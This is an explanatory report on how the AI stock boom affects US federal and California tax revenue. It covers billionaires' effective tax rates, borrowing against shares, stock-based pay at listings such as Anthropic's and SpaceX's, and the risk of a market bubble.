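The Tax Foundation also gives the main argument for the rule, which is that without it the same asset could face both the estate tax and the capital-gains tax. That is a fair point about an estate that pays the estate tax in full, but very few of the largest ones do. Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, looked at the estates of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. The estates of those who died single had a reported value of only 39 percent of what Forbes had estimated. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, then removed more than half of that, and the estates paid 39 percent on the rest:

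39% × 45% × 39% = 6.8% of the fortune

Married people paid 0.8 percent, because spouses inherit tax-free. Balkir and colleagues attribute the low reported values to legal techniques for undervaluing assets. Forbes may also have overestimated some fortunes, which would make the true rate somewhat higher than 6.8 percent.

### Borrowing against shares

An owner who needs cash can borrow against their shares, and the loan does not count as income. Tax scholars call the full strategy "buy, borrow, die". To spend $20 million, an owner whose shares have a basis near zero has to sell $26.2 million of them and pay $6.2 million in federal tax. Suppose the owner instead borrows the $20 million at 5 percent, lets the interest build up and dies ten years later. The debt is now $32.6 million. If the shares have grown 8 percent a year, the $26.2 million of unsold shares is now worth $56.7 million. The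 heirs can sell enough to repay the loan without owing income tax, and the family is $24 million better off than if the owner had sold. In this example, borrowing leaves the family worse off than selling if the shares grow less than about 2.2 percent a year.

Loans against AI shares delay sales in a boom but can force them in a crash. When the price falls, the lender can demand more security or sell the shares, and a forced sale triggers the tax that the owner was trying to avoid.

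On the best available data, rich households do little borrowing in place of selling assets. Fox and Liscow used the household survey behind the Federal Reserve's wealth estimates, which deliberately includes many more rich families than a random sample would. In 2022 it covered 256 households worth more than $62 million, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size. The richest 1 percent owed $1.02 trillion that year, about 4 percent of their $23 trillion in unrealised gains. Two-thirds of the debt was mortgages on first and second homes, and only 12 percent was loans secured on shares and other securities. More than half of these households owed less than 0.1 percent of their wealth, although about 15 percent owed more than 5 percent.

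New borrowing is the better test because it shows what people did that year instead of selling. The top 1 percent took on $62 billion of new debt in 2022. If they had raised the same sum by selling assets with average gains, they would have realised about $30 billion of gains and owed perhaps $7 billion in tax. Fox and Liscow calculate that this tax would have raised the group's average tax rate by 0.2 percentage points.

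Fox and Liscow argue in *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'* that the rich have no need to borrow. Their salaries, dividends, business profits and occasional share sales bring in more than they spend, so they can keep the rest of their assets unsold. Fox and Liscow call this "buy, save, die".

The survey excludes the Forbes 400, and the evidence on them is thinner. Fox and Liscow use company disclosures and some rough assumptions to estimate that Forbes billionaires have about $100 billion of loans outstanding. Musk has borrowed $1 billion from SpaceX and $500 million from banks. But Boll and colleagues found that the four richest Californians pledged only $3.1 billion of shares as security in seven years, all of it by Zuckerberg in a single year. That is about a quarter of what the four realised by selling and 0.4 percent of what they gained. The survey data also stop in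 2022, before the boom, and people whose wealth is now mostly in one fast-growing stock may well be borrowing more.

*No More Tax-Free Lunch for Billionaires* (Fox and Liscow, 2024) proposes taxing billionaires when they borrow against their assets. Scheuer (2025) disagrees in *Taxing capital, but right*, arguing that a borrower must eventually repay the loan, either by selling shares, which is taxable, or out of income they could otherwise have spent. His argument holds only if somebody eventually pays tax on the sale, so he would also abolish the reset of the tax basis at death. While the reset remains, Fox and Liscow's tax would collect revenue that the existing system never will.

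### What makes owners sell

The largest owners sometimes sell in bulk. In years when Musk and Bezos sold tens of billions of dollars of stock, they paid a much larger share of their gains in tax. In 2021, while Congress was debating a tax on billionaires' unrealised gains, Musk asked his Twitter followers whether he should sell a tenth of his Tesla shares. He also had a large batch of stock options close to expiry, and exercising them would create a tax bill that he had to pay in cash. Options explain Zuckerberg's biggest tax years too. He made $5.6 billion by exercising his in 2012 and 2013, when Facebook had just listed.

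Employees sell sooner and more predictably. Employers usually cover the tax on vesting shares by holding back or selling some of them, and an employee whose salary and savings both depend on one company has good reason to sell some of the rest. Venture capital funds typically promise to return their investors' money in about ten years, so they also sell shares or hand them over to those investors once a company is public and the lock-up is over. Much of the gain is untaxed because it goes to pension funds and university endowments, which are largely exempt.

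The people who sell in a boom are mostly not the ones who gained the most from it. Founders with billions can live on a tiny part of their holdings, while an employee who wants to buy a house in San Francisco probably has to sell.

### Do billionaires pay a lower tax rate than everyone else?

Whether unrealised gains count as income depends on the definition. Fox and Liscow define economic income as the income on a person's tax return plus the year's new unrealised gains. They calculated how much of it, on average, was subject to federal income tax from 2004 to 2022.

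| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of economic income that the tax counts | Federal income tax as a share of economic income |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 98% | 1.7% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 87% | 9.9% |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 75% | 13.7% |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 67% | 15.8% |
| Top 0.1 percent, without the Forbes 400 | 50% | 12.1% |
| Forbes 400 | 48% | 9.6% |

The tax rate rises with wealth until the top 0.1 percent and then falls, so the Forbes 400 pay about the same rate as people in the upper middle of the distribution. For the top 1 percent as a whole, the tax covers 60 percent of economic income, or about 71 percent after adjusting for inflation.

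Fox and Liscow could not follow the same families from year to year, so they assumed that each group's total unrealised gains grew at the group's average rate since 1989, around 6 percent a year for all households together. This smooths out booms and crashes. California's billionaires gained more than 30 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, so in those years the income tax must have covered far less than half of their economic income.

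Balkir and colleagues had better data on the very richest. They used names, birth dates and states to match 98 percent of the Forbes 400 to federal tax records for 2010 to 2020. They counted every tax these people paid to any government, including their share of the taxes of companies they own. Unlike Fox and Liscow, they define economic income as wages, the owner's share of company profits (whether or not the company paid them out) and half of realised capital gains. They left out the other half because profits that a company keeps push up its share price, so counting both the profits and the full gains would count the same money twice.

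By this measure, the richest 400 or so Americans paid 23.8 percent of their income in tax from 2018 to 2020, or between 21.7 and 26.4 percent under different assumptions. The whole population paid 30.2 percent and the highest-paid wage earners about 45 percent. Corporation tax made up more than a third of the tax paid by the richest 400. Their rate had been around 30 percent until 2017, when Congress cut the federal corporation tax from 35 to 21 percent and let businesses deduct the full cost of investments immediately.

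The 24 percent figure leaves paper gains out of income, so it does not measure how far they escape tax. Balkir and colleagues also calculated a rate that includes them, dividing the taxes paid from 2010 to 2019 by the whole increase in wealth plus those taxes. The rate was 21.2 percent for the Forbes group and 21.5 percent for the population. The gap nearly disappears, partly because most of that decade came before the 2017 tax cut and probably also because ordinary families have large untaxed gains in houses and pensions.

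For the owners of AI companies, economic income and wealth gains are very different. Boll and colleagues estimate that Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang paid 19.5 percent of their economic income in tax between 2019 and 2025, but only 3.8 percent of their wealth gains. If a founder's company loses money, the founder's economic income from it is negative, even if the shares are worth $20 billion.

The economist David Splinter thinks that 24 percent is much too low. He summarises his argument in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025), and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists his corrections. Removing the capital gains that Balkir and colleagues count as income, which he considers double-counting, adds 3 points. Forbes often credits one person with a fortune that a family spreads across several tax returns, and allowing for this adds 8 points.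 State and local taxes that he believes are missing from the federal data add 3 more, bringing the rate to 38 percent. He also counts benefits such as Social Security as income and subtracts refundable tax credits, which lowers the rate for the whole population from 30 to 25 percent.

The family correction is the largest, but it matters least for AI founders, whose holdings appear under their own names in company filings. The 19.5 percent figure for the four Californians doesn't depend on how Forbes counts families. However, it covers only their stakes in their own companies, and Saez and Zucman worked on both studies. Splinter and his opponents agree that the wealthiest pay a lower rate than the people with the very highest incomes. Even by his figures, the wealthiest pay 38 percent and the people with the very highest incomes pay 45 percent.

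The Cato Institute also objects to charging shareholders with the whole corporation tax, since many economists think workers bear at least half of it through lower wages. Balkir and colleagues reply that assigning some of the tax to workers would lower the billionaires' rate further. Cato gets a higher rate, 30 percent before Splinter's other corrections, because it drops undistributed profits from income along with the tax on them. The remaining income is mostly what the owners chose to take, and nobody disputes that they pay a substantial rate on that. Adding charitable gifts brings Splinter's figure to 59 percent, but donors decide where their gifts go, so gifts are a poor substitute for taxes here.

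Rauh and Jaros, in *Taxing the Same Few Households Won't Reduce California's Risk*, repeat Splinter's objections and add that the argument is irrelevant to a state worried about unstable revenue. They think the important questions for such a state are how it structures its taxes and how it spends the money.

### Is a rise in price income?

One long tradition in economics counts unrealised gains as income. Robert Haig and Henry Simons, two American economists of the 1920s and 1930s, defined income as what a person consumes plus the change in the person's wealth. By their definition, the founder whose shares rose by $15 billion had an income of $15 billion, whether or not the founder sold. The reasoning is that the founder could have sold the shares and spent the money, and keeping them does not make the founder poorer than someone who earned the same amount in wages.

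The other side asks what the shares will ever pay. A standard formula for the value of a company whose payments to its owners grow at a steady rate is:

value = cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth)

The cash flow is what the company can pay its owners next year, and the discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand. Suppose the cash flow is $10 billion, the discount rate is 9 percent and growth is 4 percent. The company is worth $10 billion ÷ (0.09 − 0.04) = $200 billion. That value could double in three simple ways.

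| | Cash next year | Discount rate | Growth | Value | Cash in year 10 | Cash in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10bn | 9% | 4% | $200bn | $14bn | $31bn |
| Investors accept a lower return | $10bn | 6.5% | 4% | $400bn | $14bn | $31bn |
| Profits double at once | $20bn | 9% | 4% | $400bn | $28bn | $62bn |
| Investors expect faster growth | $10bn | 9% | 6.5% | $400bn | $18bn | $62bn |

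An owner of 1 percent of the company gains $2 billion on paper in all three cases. If the price has risen only because investors accept a lower return, an owner who never sells receives the same payments as before. The owner can use the gain only by selling, and the buyer then pays twice as much for the same stream of cash. If profits have doubled, an owner who keeps the shares is twice as well off. In the third case, that owner is better off if the forecast comes true.

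Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues measure this in *Asset-Price Redistribution*. For each year, they multiply a person's net sales of an asset by the gap between its price and a baseline price that rises only as fast as dividends, then discount the results to the present and add them up. When prices rise, sellers gain, buyers lose, and people who do neither are unaffected. For the founder who sold 1 million shares after a $150 rise in the price, the gain is $150 million, not $15 billion, provided that the company's future payments have not changed.

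One study used records of every Norwegian's financial transactions from 1994 to 2019. Rising prices had made nearly everyone wealthier on paper, by 16 percent of their total wealth on average, but the average gain in welfare was about zero as a share of wealth. The 1 percent who fared worst lost $185,000 or more, and the 1 percent who fared best gained $273,000 or more. The wealthiest 1 percent gained $73,000 on average, because rich Norwegians tended to be net sellers of shares and to benefit from cheaper debt. People aged 15 or younger at the end of 1993 lost around $13,000, mostly because they later had to buy expensive houses.

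Norway's boom mainly involved housing and falling interest rates, so its figures are a poor guide to AI shares. The formula is also exact only for small price changes. When Fagereng and colleagues allowed for large changes, and for higher prices letting owners borrow more, the sizes of their estimates changed but the pattern did not. Their measure also covers only what people can eventually spend. A founder who never sells still gets votes, influence and a company that can use its expensive shares to buy other companies.

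Aguiar, Moll (who also worked on the Norwegian study) and Scheuer, in *Putting the ‘Finance’ into ‘Public Finance’*, study which taxes a government should use to redistribute. In their model, investors start out with different amounts of a risky asset and a safe bond, and the asset's price can move for any reason. When the price rises because investors accept a lower return, the best tax falls on people who sell and compensates people who buy. When it rises because the company pays out more, people who keep their shares gain too, but a dividend tax catches that gain as the money arrives. A government that taxes both realised gains and dividends therefore doesn't need to know why the price rose. A tax on unrealised gains is right only in special cases. The paper has now appeared in *Econometrica*, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capital gains vs. wealth taxes* (2026), which concludes that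 wealth taxes "lose the comparison".

They would also change the present American system. The government would tax an investor's sales minus purchases, so a founder could swap shares in one company for an index fund without a tax bill, which would end the lock-in effect. It would also adjust gains for inflation, compensate losses properly and end the reset at death. Fox and Liscow, who want higher tax rates on income already reported to the IRS, also call the reset "indefensible".

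The model assumes that investors care only about what they can consume, so it leaves out a billionaire's political power. Its analysis of realistic taxes covers only two periods and gives no tax rates. It also works better for an economy in which companies pay out their profits, whereas Alphabet and Meta paid no dividend until 2024.

### If the profits never come

AI valuations look most like the last row of the table. Boll and colleagues attribute the four Californians' gains to expectations of much higher future profits. Nvidia's profits have already grown enormously, but Anthropic and SpaceX are valued for the money investors expect them to make later. In the example, only about a fifth of the $400 billion value comes from the first ten years of payments.

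Suppose the company pays out what investors expected for two years, and investors then decide that growth will be 4 percent after all. Next year's cash flow is $11.3 billion, so the company's value falls from $454 billion to $11.3 billion ÷ 0.05, or about $227 billion. An owner of 1 percent who held throughout has collected $206 million in payments, almost the same as the $204 million that 4 percent growth would have brought. The paper gain has disappeared without making this owner much richer.

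An owner who sold 1 percent of the company when it was valued at $400 billion received $4 billion, and the buyer now has shares worth $2.27 billion. The seller's gain was real, but it came from the buyer rather than from the company's profits.

The government shares in the seller's gain and may share in the buyer's loss. If the seller's basis was near zero, the federal tax was $952 million, twice the tax on a sale at the original value. But the buyer has a loss of $1.73 billion, which can offset taxable gains elsewhere and save up to $412 million in tax. So the treasury collects an extra $476 million in the boom and may give most of it back over the following years, unless the buyer has no other gains to offset or is a pension fund, which has no tax to save.

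Under a tax on unrealised gains at the same rate, the owner who held would have owed $476 million on a gain that later vanished. The government would then have had to refund the money in the middle of a crash or keep tax on income the owner never received. Aguiar and colleagues make this argument about start-ups, citing research that founders end up with nothing in more than 80 percent of US venture capital deals. Scheuer counts changes in investors' beliefs among the "discount rate" reasons for a price to move, so a bubble is close to a pure discount-rate change, from which only sellers gain.

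By the same argument, an owner who held the shares would be richer in every sense if the profits do arrive. The case for waiting to tax the gain then depends on the tax eventually coming due. Dividends would bring in some of that tax, but a company can keep its profits or buy back its own shares, and the founder can hold until the reset at death wipes out the taxable gain.

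## How much tax has the boom brought in?

In California, tax on realised gains and stock-based pay at ten technology companies now makes up roughly a quarter of state income tax. The federal government collects more dollars from the same sources, but they are a much smaller share of its $5.6 trillion in yearly revenue.

| Channel | Who pays | How the money arrives | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
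| Stock-based pay | The employer, out of the employee's shares | Withholding from pay | Days after vesting |
| Realised gains | The seller | Estimated payments, then a tax return | A few weeks to 21 months after the sale |
| Business income | The owner, or the business on the owner's behalf | Estimated payments, then a tax return | A few weeks to 21 months after the income |
| Corporation tax | The company | Quarterly instalments, then a tax return | Mostly within a few months of the profit |

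Tax arrives latest from people who sell early in the year and file late. Taxpayers with extensions may not make their final payment until 15 October of the following year, according to the State of Minnesota's *Budget & Economic Forecast* (2025), so tax on a sale in January 2025 could arrive in October 2026. Overall, growth in California's income tax revenue follows the technology-heavy Nasdaq index with a lag of about ten months, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California's Upcoming Budget*.

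### California's realised gains

California's Department of Finance estimated in its *Revenue Estimates* (2026), published in May, that Californians realised $287 billion of capital gains in 2025, more than double the $131 billion of 2023 and second only to the $349 billion of 2021. The 2025 gains equalled 8 percent of the state's personal income, a level reached in only three other periods in 30 years: the internet boom, the housing bubble of the mid-2000s and the pandemic surge.

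The department's figure for 2024 is probably a mistake. Its text gives $223 billion, but it also reports growth of 58 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025, and both rates point to a lower number:

$131 billion × 1.58 = $207 billion

$287 billion ÷ 1.39 = $206 billion

In January the department forecast gains of $223 billion for 2025, $64 billion less than its May estimate. Someone seems to have used the January forecast for 2025 in place of the 2024 result.

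California taxes capital gains like any other income, at rates up to 13.3 percent. Voters made the 10 to 12 percent rates on top earners permanent in November 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). If the state collects about 10 cents on each dollar of gains, the rise in gains since 2023 brings in around $16 billion more tax a year. Measuring from 2023 overstates the boom's effect, because share prices had fallen the year before. The state probably collects less from gains now than in 2021, even though share prices are far higher. One likely reason is that so much of the new wealth belongs to founders who rarely sell their shares.

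The Legislative Analyst's Office found that tax payments in December 2025 and January 2026, which mostly cover investment and business income, were more than 50 percent higher than a year earlier, and April's were up nearly 50 percent. It had seen such growth only a handful of times, notably in 2000 and 2021. Part of the jump may be because the tax authorities let people in Los Angeles County delay their payments until October 2025 after that January's wildfires, which would have lowered the figures for early 2025.

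Both budget offices raised their forecasts in May. The Department of Finance added $16.8 billion to its estimate of General Fund revenue for the three fiscal years from 2024-25 to 2026-27, before transfers and new tax proposals. Of this, $13.5 billion came from capital gains and related income, and $2.2 billion from stock-based pay. Changes to other kinds of personal income largely cancelled each other out. The LAO raised its estimate for the same years by $25 billion, almost all of it from income tax.

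These upgrades measure how far off the earlier forecasts were, not how much tax the boom has produced. If the department had foreseen the whole boom, it would have had nothing to revise, but the state would have collected the same amount of tax. The department had already raised its income-tax forecast by $36.7 billion in January, in the State of California budget proposal, partly because it expected faster wage growth. May's $15.7 billion increase brings the total revision to $52.4 billion over three years.

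In the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), income tax revenue rises 16 percent, from $131.3 billion in 2024-25 to $152.4 billion in 2025-26, then falls to $146.7 billion in 2026-27. Taxed at 10 percent, the gains of 2025 would account for about $29 billion of the 2025-26 total.

The slip has not shown up so far. From April through October, the state's tax revenue was $7.7 billion ahead of budget (Sisney, 2026, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*).

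### Stock-based pay

About 70 percent of California's income tax comes through withholding, and a growing part of that is tax on pay in company stock. In December 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that stock pay at the state's large technology companies produced roughly $10 billion a year in withholding, or 10 percent of the total. A year later, the office's *California Economy and Taxes* put the figure at $14 billion, or 13 percent. Stock pay at ten companies accounted for nearly 40 percent of the growth in withholding in 2026.

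Nobody reports these numbers directly, so the LAO estimates them from the companies' financial reports. It assumes what share of each workforce lives in California and what share of the withheld tax goes to the state. If one of those assumptions is off, the total could be wrong by a billion dollars or more. The trend is easier to believe because it follows the companies' share prices.

The Department of Finance expected withholding growth to slow from 8.1 percent in 2025 to 5.3 percent in 2026, but growth has held up so far. In November 2026, withholding was about 8 percent higher than a year earlier, excluding one-time effects, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

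### Business income and corporation tax

Many lawyers, fund managers and owners of private companies earn income through partnerships and similar businesses that pay no ordinary corporation tax. The owners report the profit on their own tax returns instead. A market boom raises this income too, because fund managers take a share of investors' profits, and law firms and banks charge for arranging listings.

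California's accounts make this revenue hard to trace. A pass-through business can pay tax on its owners' behalf, called the pass-through entity tax, and the owners get a credit against their own income tax. The state books the payment as corporation tax, so rich people's income tax appears under the wrong heading. The Legislative Analyst's Office noticed this in the strong collections of December and January.

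Owners also claim the credits after the businesses make the payments. In May the department raised its forecast of the business payments by $4.3 billion and cut its income-tax forecast by $2.2 billion to account for the extra credits. The $2.1 billion difference is part of the $16.8 billion upgrade, although owners will presumably claim much of it back in later years.

California's corporation tax has not boomed if the pass-through tax is excluded. In May the department cut its forecast for the tax, excluding the pass-through tax, by $1.6 billion. Companies' taxable profits in the state fell 2 percent in 2024, a year in which technology shares soared. The state also limited companies' use of tax credits and past losses from 2024 to 2026, which contributed to a 12.4 percent rise in revenue from its three main taxes in 2024-25. So a change in the law produced some of the growth in California's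 revenue that newspapers tend to credit to AI.

### What the listings paid

Facebook's 2012 listing brought California about $1.3 billion in tax, or 1.25 percent of the company's $104 billion valuation, according to *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the same ratio, SpaceX, worth about $2.5 trillion a few days after its listing in June, would have produced $31 billion. Anthropic, which different reports in November valued at $1.1 trillion to $1.75 trillion, would have produced $14 billion to $22 billion.

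The LAO estimates that Anthropic's listing added about $1 billion to withholding in November. Withholding that month was $3.2 billion, or 42 percent, higher than in November 2025, but $1.6 billion of the increase came from the timing of a holiday.

Facebook paid many of its staff in double-trigger stock units. Employees received the shares only after they had worked long enough and the company had listed, so years of stock pay became taxable all at once. SpaceX used single-trigger units, which require only the years of work. Many of its employees had already paid income tax on their shares before the listing, RTTNews reported.

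For example, an employee's 1,000 units might vest in four equal parts over four years, at share prices of $10, $20, $40 and $60, before the company lists at $80.

Single trigger: 250 × ($10 + $20 + $40 + $60) = $32,500 of taxable pay, spread over four years

Double trigger: 1,000 × $80 = $80,000 of taxable pay in the year of the listing

The missing $47,500 is now an unrealised gain. If the employee sells, California taxes it at the same rates as pay, so the state's revenue may only be delayed. But the employee can choose when to sell, or move to Texas first, and then California will usually get nothing from the gain. The federal government loses more, because its top rate on the $47,500 drops from 37 percent to 23.8 percent.

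Private companies have also begun to let staff sell shares before a listing, often in company-organised sales to investors. An employee who sells at $40 pays tax on $40, and any later gain goes to the buyer, who may be a pension fund that pays no tax or a fund whose investors live elsewhere. The Department of Finance cited these early sales as a reason to expect a smaller backlog of untaxed pay, and in May it assumed no revenue from any of the listings. Stanciuc adds that some shareholders borrow against their shares to delay selling.

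Anthropic's $1 billion also gives a rough idea of how much stock became taxable. Employers in California usually withhold about 10 percent of stock pay for the state, which suggests around $10 billion of shares. The company's employees held $232 billion of stock in total, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). If both numbers are about right, roughly 4 percent of the employees' stock went through withholding in November. The rest includes shares taxed earlier, shares and options not yet taxable, and holdings of staff outside California.

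Employees in the 13.3 percent bracket will owe about another $300 million on the November shares when they file in April 2027. Most of the tax on sales after the lock-up, which would normally end in mid-May, would come in late 2027 and 2028. Applying California's top rate to the full $232 billion gives $31 billion, but the state is likely to collect far less, because that figure does not account for tax already paid, employees who live elsewhere, gifts to charity or any fall in the price.

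Facebook's $1.3 billion probably covers more than one month, so comparing it directly with Anthropic's $1 billion makes Anthropic's figure look too small. But the gap is too wide for timing alone to explain.

The money that Anthropic itself raised produced no corporation tax, because what investors pay for new shares is not profit.

### The federal government's surprise

The Congressional Budget Office (2026), or CBO, Congress's nonpartisan budget adviser, projected in February that the federal government would collect $5.6 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September. Higher asset values led CBO to expect more realised gains over the coming decade, according to the American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026). The think tank gives no separate figure for these gains, which are part of changes to the economic forecast that lowered projected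 deficits by $573 billion over ten years, mostly through higher output and taxable income. CBO also added $902 billion to individual income taxes for "technical" reasons, its term for revisions that neither new laws nor the economic forecast explains.

CBO's August estimate then put individual income and payroll taxes for the year about $75 billion above its February projection, according to *关税“回旋镖”重创财政* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The difference is 1.3 percent of federal revenue, and errors of that size are not unusual. CBO's January 2025 revenue projection for 2025 was too low by $203 billion, or 4 percent, and tariffs accounted for about half of the error, according to the agency's review of its own accuracy (Congressional Budget Office, 2026).

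Despite the extra $75 billion, the federal deficit reached $2 trillion in the first eleven months of the fiscal year, according to Revell (2026), in *Federal budget deficit hits $2T in first 11 months of fiscal year*. In February the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and CBO cut its estimate of customs revenue by $250 billion.

One source on how much of the growth came from shares is the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026), which compares the eight months from October 2025 with the same months a year earlier.

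| Federal receipts, October to May | Change on the year | Main influences |
|---|---|---|
| Tax withheld from pay | +$103 billion (4%) | Wages, with some stock-based pay |
| Tax that people pay themselves | +$75 billion (9%) | Realised gains, business income, postponed deadlines |
| Refunds and smaller items | −$30 billion | Probably the 2025 tax law |
| Corporation tax | −$88 billion (30%) | Larger deductions for investment |

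The $75 billion in the table is growth over the previous year, and it matches the August surprise only by coincidence.

Wages account for most of the first row. By June the increase in withholding had reached $115 billion, which CBO attributed to rising wages, according to Thomson Reuters' *CBO Estimates FY 2026 Budget Deficit Hits $1.4 Trillion* (2026). The California estimates allow a rough check. If the state's withholding on stock pay rose by $4 billion in a year, at a rate of about 10 percent, taxable stock pay rose by about $40 billion. Federal withholding on that amount, at 22 to 37 percent, would be $9 billion to $15 billion a year, or at most about $10 billion in eight months. Companies outside California, such as Microsoft and Amazon, would add to that, but ordinary pay must still account for the great majority of the $103 billion.

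Shares matter more in the second row, but so does the timing of tax deadlines. People's own payments rose by $41 billion, or 68 percent, in October and November 2025 alone, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for November 2025* (2025), partly because some taxpayers with postponed deadlines had to settle bills from 2024 and 2025 that October. Without those two months, the increase was $34 billion, or only about 4 percent, while California's equivalent payments rose by half.

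Californians' capital gains rose by about $80 billion between 2024 and 2025, based on the state Department of Finance's growth rates. The federal tax on that, at the top rate of 23.8 percent, is up to $19 billion. California, with about an eighth of the country's people, could therefore account for a quarter of the $75 billion increase. Gains in other states must have added more, but business income and late payments also explain part of the increase. Shares perhaps brought in a few tens of billions in total, well short of the full $75 billion.

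The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) reported that income tax people paid directly, rather than through withholding, grew by $105 billion, or 11 percent, in fiscal 2025. Growth looked slower than it was because postponed deadlines in 2023 had moved $35 billion of payments from fiscal 2023 into fiscal 2024, which raised the 2024 total.

The 2025 tax law, by contrast, reduces revenue. It lowers projected individual income tax by $4.4 trillion over ten years, but most of that comes from extending tax cuts that would have expired, which does not make receipts fall from one year to the next. The law's new cuts do, and they probably reached many households as refunds this spring. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for February 2026* (2026) shows that by the end of February, tax paid directly rather than through withholding, plus other smaller items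 and minus refunds, had brought in $80 billion more than by the same point a year earlier. By the end of May the difference had shrunk to $45 billion.

Corporation tax receipts have fallen during the boom. By July they were down $89 billion, or 23 percent, which CBO attributed to larger deductions for investment. AI companies and the businesses that build data centres for them are among the country's biggest investors. They have probably contributed to the fall, so AI may well have cost the treasury money through this tax.

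### Why nobody can label a tax dollar "AI"

A tax return shows what somebody sold and for how much, but not why the price rose. Someone who sells an index fund is selling shares in AI companies alongside banks and supermarkets. Virginia is not the centre of the AI industry, but it expected its fiscal 2026 revenue to beat the forecast by $585.5 million, mainly because people paid more tax directly and claimed smaller refunds, according to the Virginia Governor's Office (2026). Some of that surely came from the AI boom through Virginians' investments, but there is no way to tell how much.

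Gains from before the boom make its tax revenue even harder to measure. Suppose an investor bought a share for $20 in 2010 and sold it for $250 in 2025, and the share was worth $100 at the end of 2022. The taxable gain is $230, of which only $150 arose during the boom. Even if AI caused the entire rise since 2022, about a third of the tax comes from earlier growth. But the boom may have prompted the sale, and otherwise the government might have waited another decade to collect that third.

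Withholding is even harder to break down, because an employer sends the government one sum for salaries, bonuses and vested shares. The US Treasury doesn't even know at first how much of the federal money is income tax and how much is payroll tax. It estimates the split and corrects it later, once by as much as $34 billion.

In late 2025, California's tax withholding, excluding stock pay at the big technology companies, was growing about 8 percent a year, while employment was flat and total pay was rising only about 2 percent. The LAO could not find the source but suspected the stock market, because withholding had also fallen after share prices slumped in 2022. In the last quarter of that year, it was down nearly $3 billion from a year earlier, even though jobs and wages were steady. Lower stock pay at the technology companies explained only a small part of the drop.

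## Is the boom a bubble, and how far could prices fall?

Much of the tax revenue from the boom depends on share prices staying high, and the California legislature's budget advisers doubt that they will. They think the boom looks like a bubble, in which companies' share prices rise far more than their likely earnings justify, and the rise lasts only while buyers expect to resell for more.

### The case for a bubble

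*The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published by the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO) on 18 November, says the boom is at "a dangerous stage". Since late 2022 the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, has doubled, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 has risen more than 150 percent. The LAO thinks the boom shares several features with past bubbles that ended in crashes.

A fast rise in share prices is weak evidence of a bubble on its own, because profits might have risen just as fast. The Legislative Analyst's Office provided better evidence in November 2025, when it compared the market with every quarter since 1952 on three measures: the yearly return a buyer could expect at current prices, which is low when shares are expensive; the two-year growth in investors' borrowing to buy shares; and the two-year growth in households' shareholdings. It found that the market looked like earlier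 overheated markets on all three, and in the past such readings had pointed to a downturn within a couple of years.

Borrowing can turn a fall in share prices into a much larger one. An investor with $100 who borrows another $100 can buy $200 of shares. If the price drops 25 percent, the shares are worth $150, the debt is still $100, and the investor has lost half of their own money. The lender may then demand cash, and investors who have to sell shares to raise it push the price down further.

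The three measures overlap, though. When prices rise 50 percent in two years, households' holdings grow even if nobody buys a share, and investors can borrow more against them. There have also been only a handful of overheated markets since 1952. The readings are good evidence that shares are expensive, but much weaker evidence about when they will fall.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is worried too. On 4 December it raised its forecast of world growth in 2026 to 3.2 percent, according to Euronews' *Global economy to grow 3.2% in 2026 despite energy shock, OECD says* (2026). It also modelled a worse case, in which energy prices stay high and share prices fall further. That would cut world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028, according to The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026). Because the scenario combines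 an energy shock with a market fall, it doesn't show the effect of the market fall alone.

The OECD is particularly worried about debt. Feng (2026) reports in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* that AI companies are borrowing more and using more complicated financing, which could amplify a fall in prices and spread it through the financial system. The Bank of England warned of a sharp correction as early as October 2025.

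### Price-earnings ratios and the weight of the largest companies

The usual test of whether a share is expensive is its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A company that earns $10 a share and trades at $200 has a ratio of 20, and its yearly profit is 5 percent of its share price. A ten-year US government bond paid almost the same on 4 December, 5.02 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Anyone who pays more than 20 times profits is therefore counting on the profits to grow. The long-run average ratio for large American companies is about 16, and in early 2000 the S&P 500 traded at about 30 times profits.

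Growth can justify a very high ratio of price to profits. A company with profits of $10 billion and a valuation of $400 billion has a ratio of 40. If investors will pay only 20 times profits in four years, the company's profits must double to $20 billion by then to support the same valuation.

| Profit growth per year | Profit after four years | Valuation at 20 times profit | Change in valuation |
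|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $28.6 billion | $571 billion | +43% |
| 5% | $12.2 billion | $243 billion | −39% |

The ratio can also make a whole industry's shares look cheaper than they are during an investment boom. If a cloud company buys $100 billion of AI chips and expects to use them for five years, the chipmaker records $100 billion of sales at once, while the buyer records a cost of only $20 billion a year. Their combined profit in the first year is therefore $80 billion higher than their combined cash flow. When the buying slows, the chipmaker's sales drop while the buyer's costs continue, so a chipmaker's modest ratio today may be based on unusually high profits.

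Another warning sign is how much of the index a few companies make up. In October 2025 the Bank of England put the five largest at close to 30 percent of the S&P 500, more than at any time in 50 years. The trading on 4 December 2026 gives a rough idea of the technology sector's weight. The S&P 500 fell 1.47 percent and its technology shares fell just over 3.8 percent. If the other sectors broke even on average:

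1.47% ÷ 3.8% = 39% of the index

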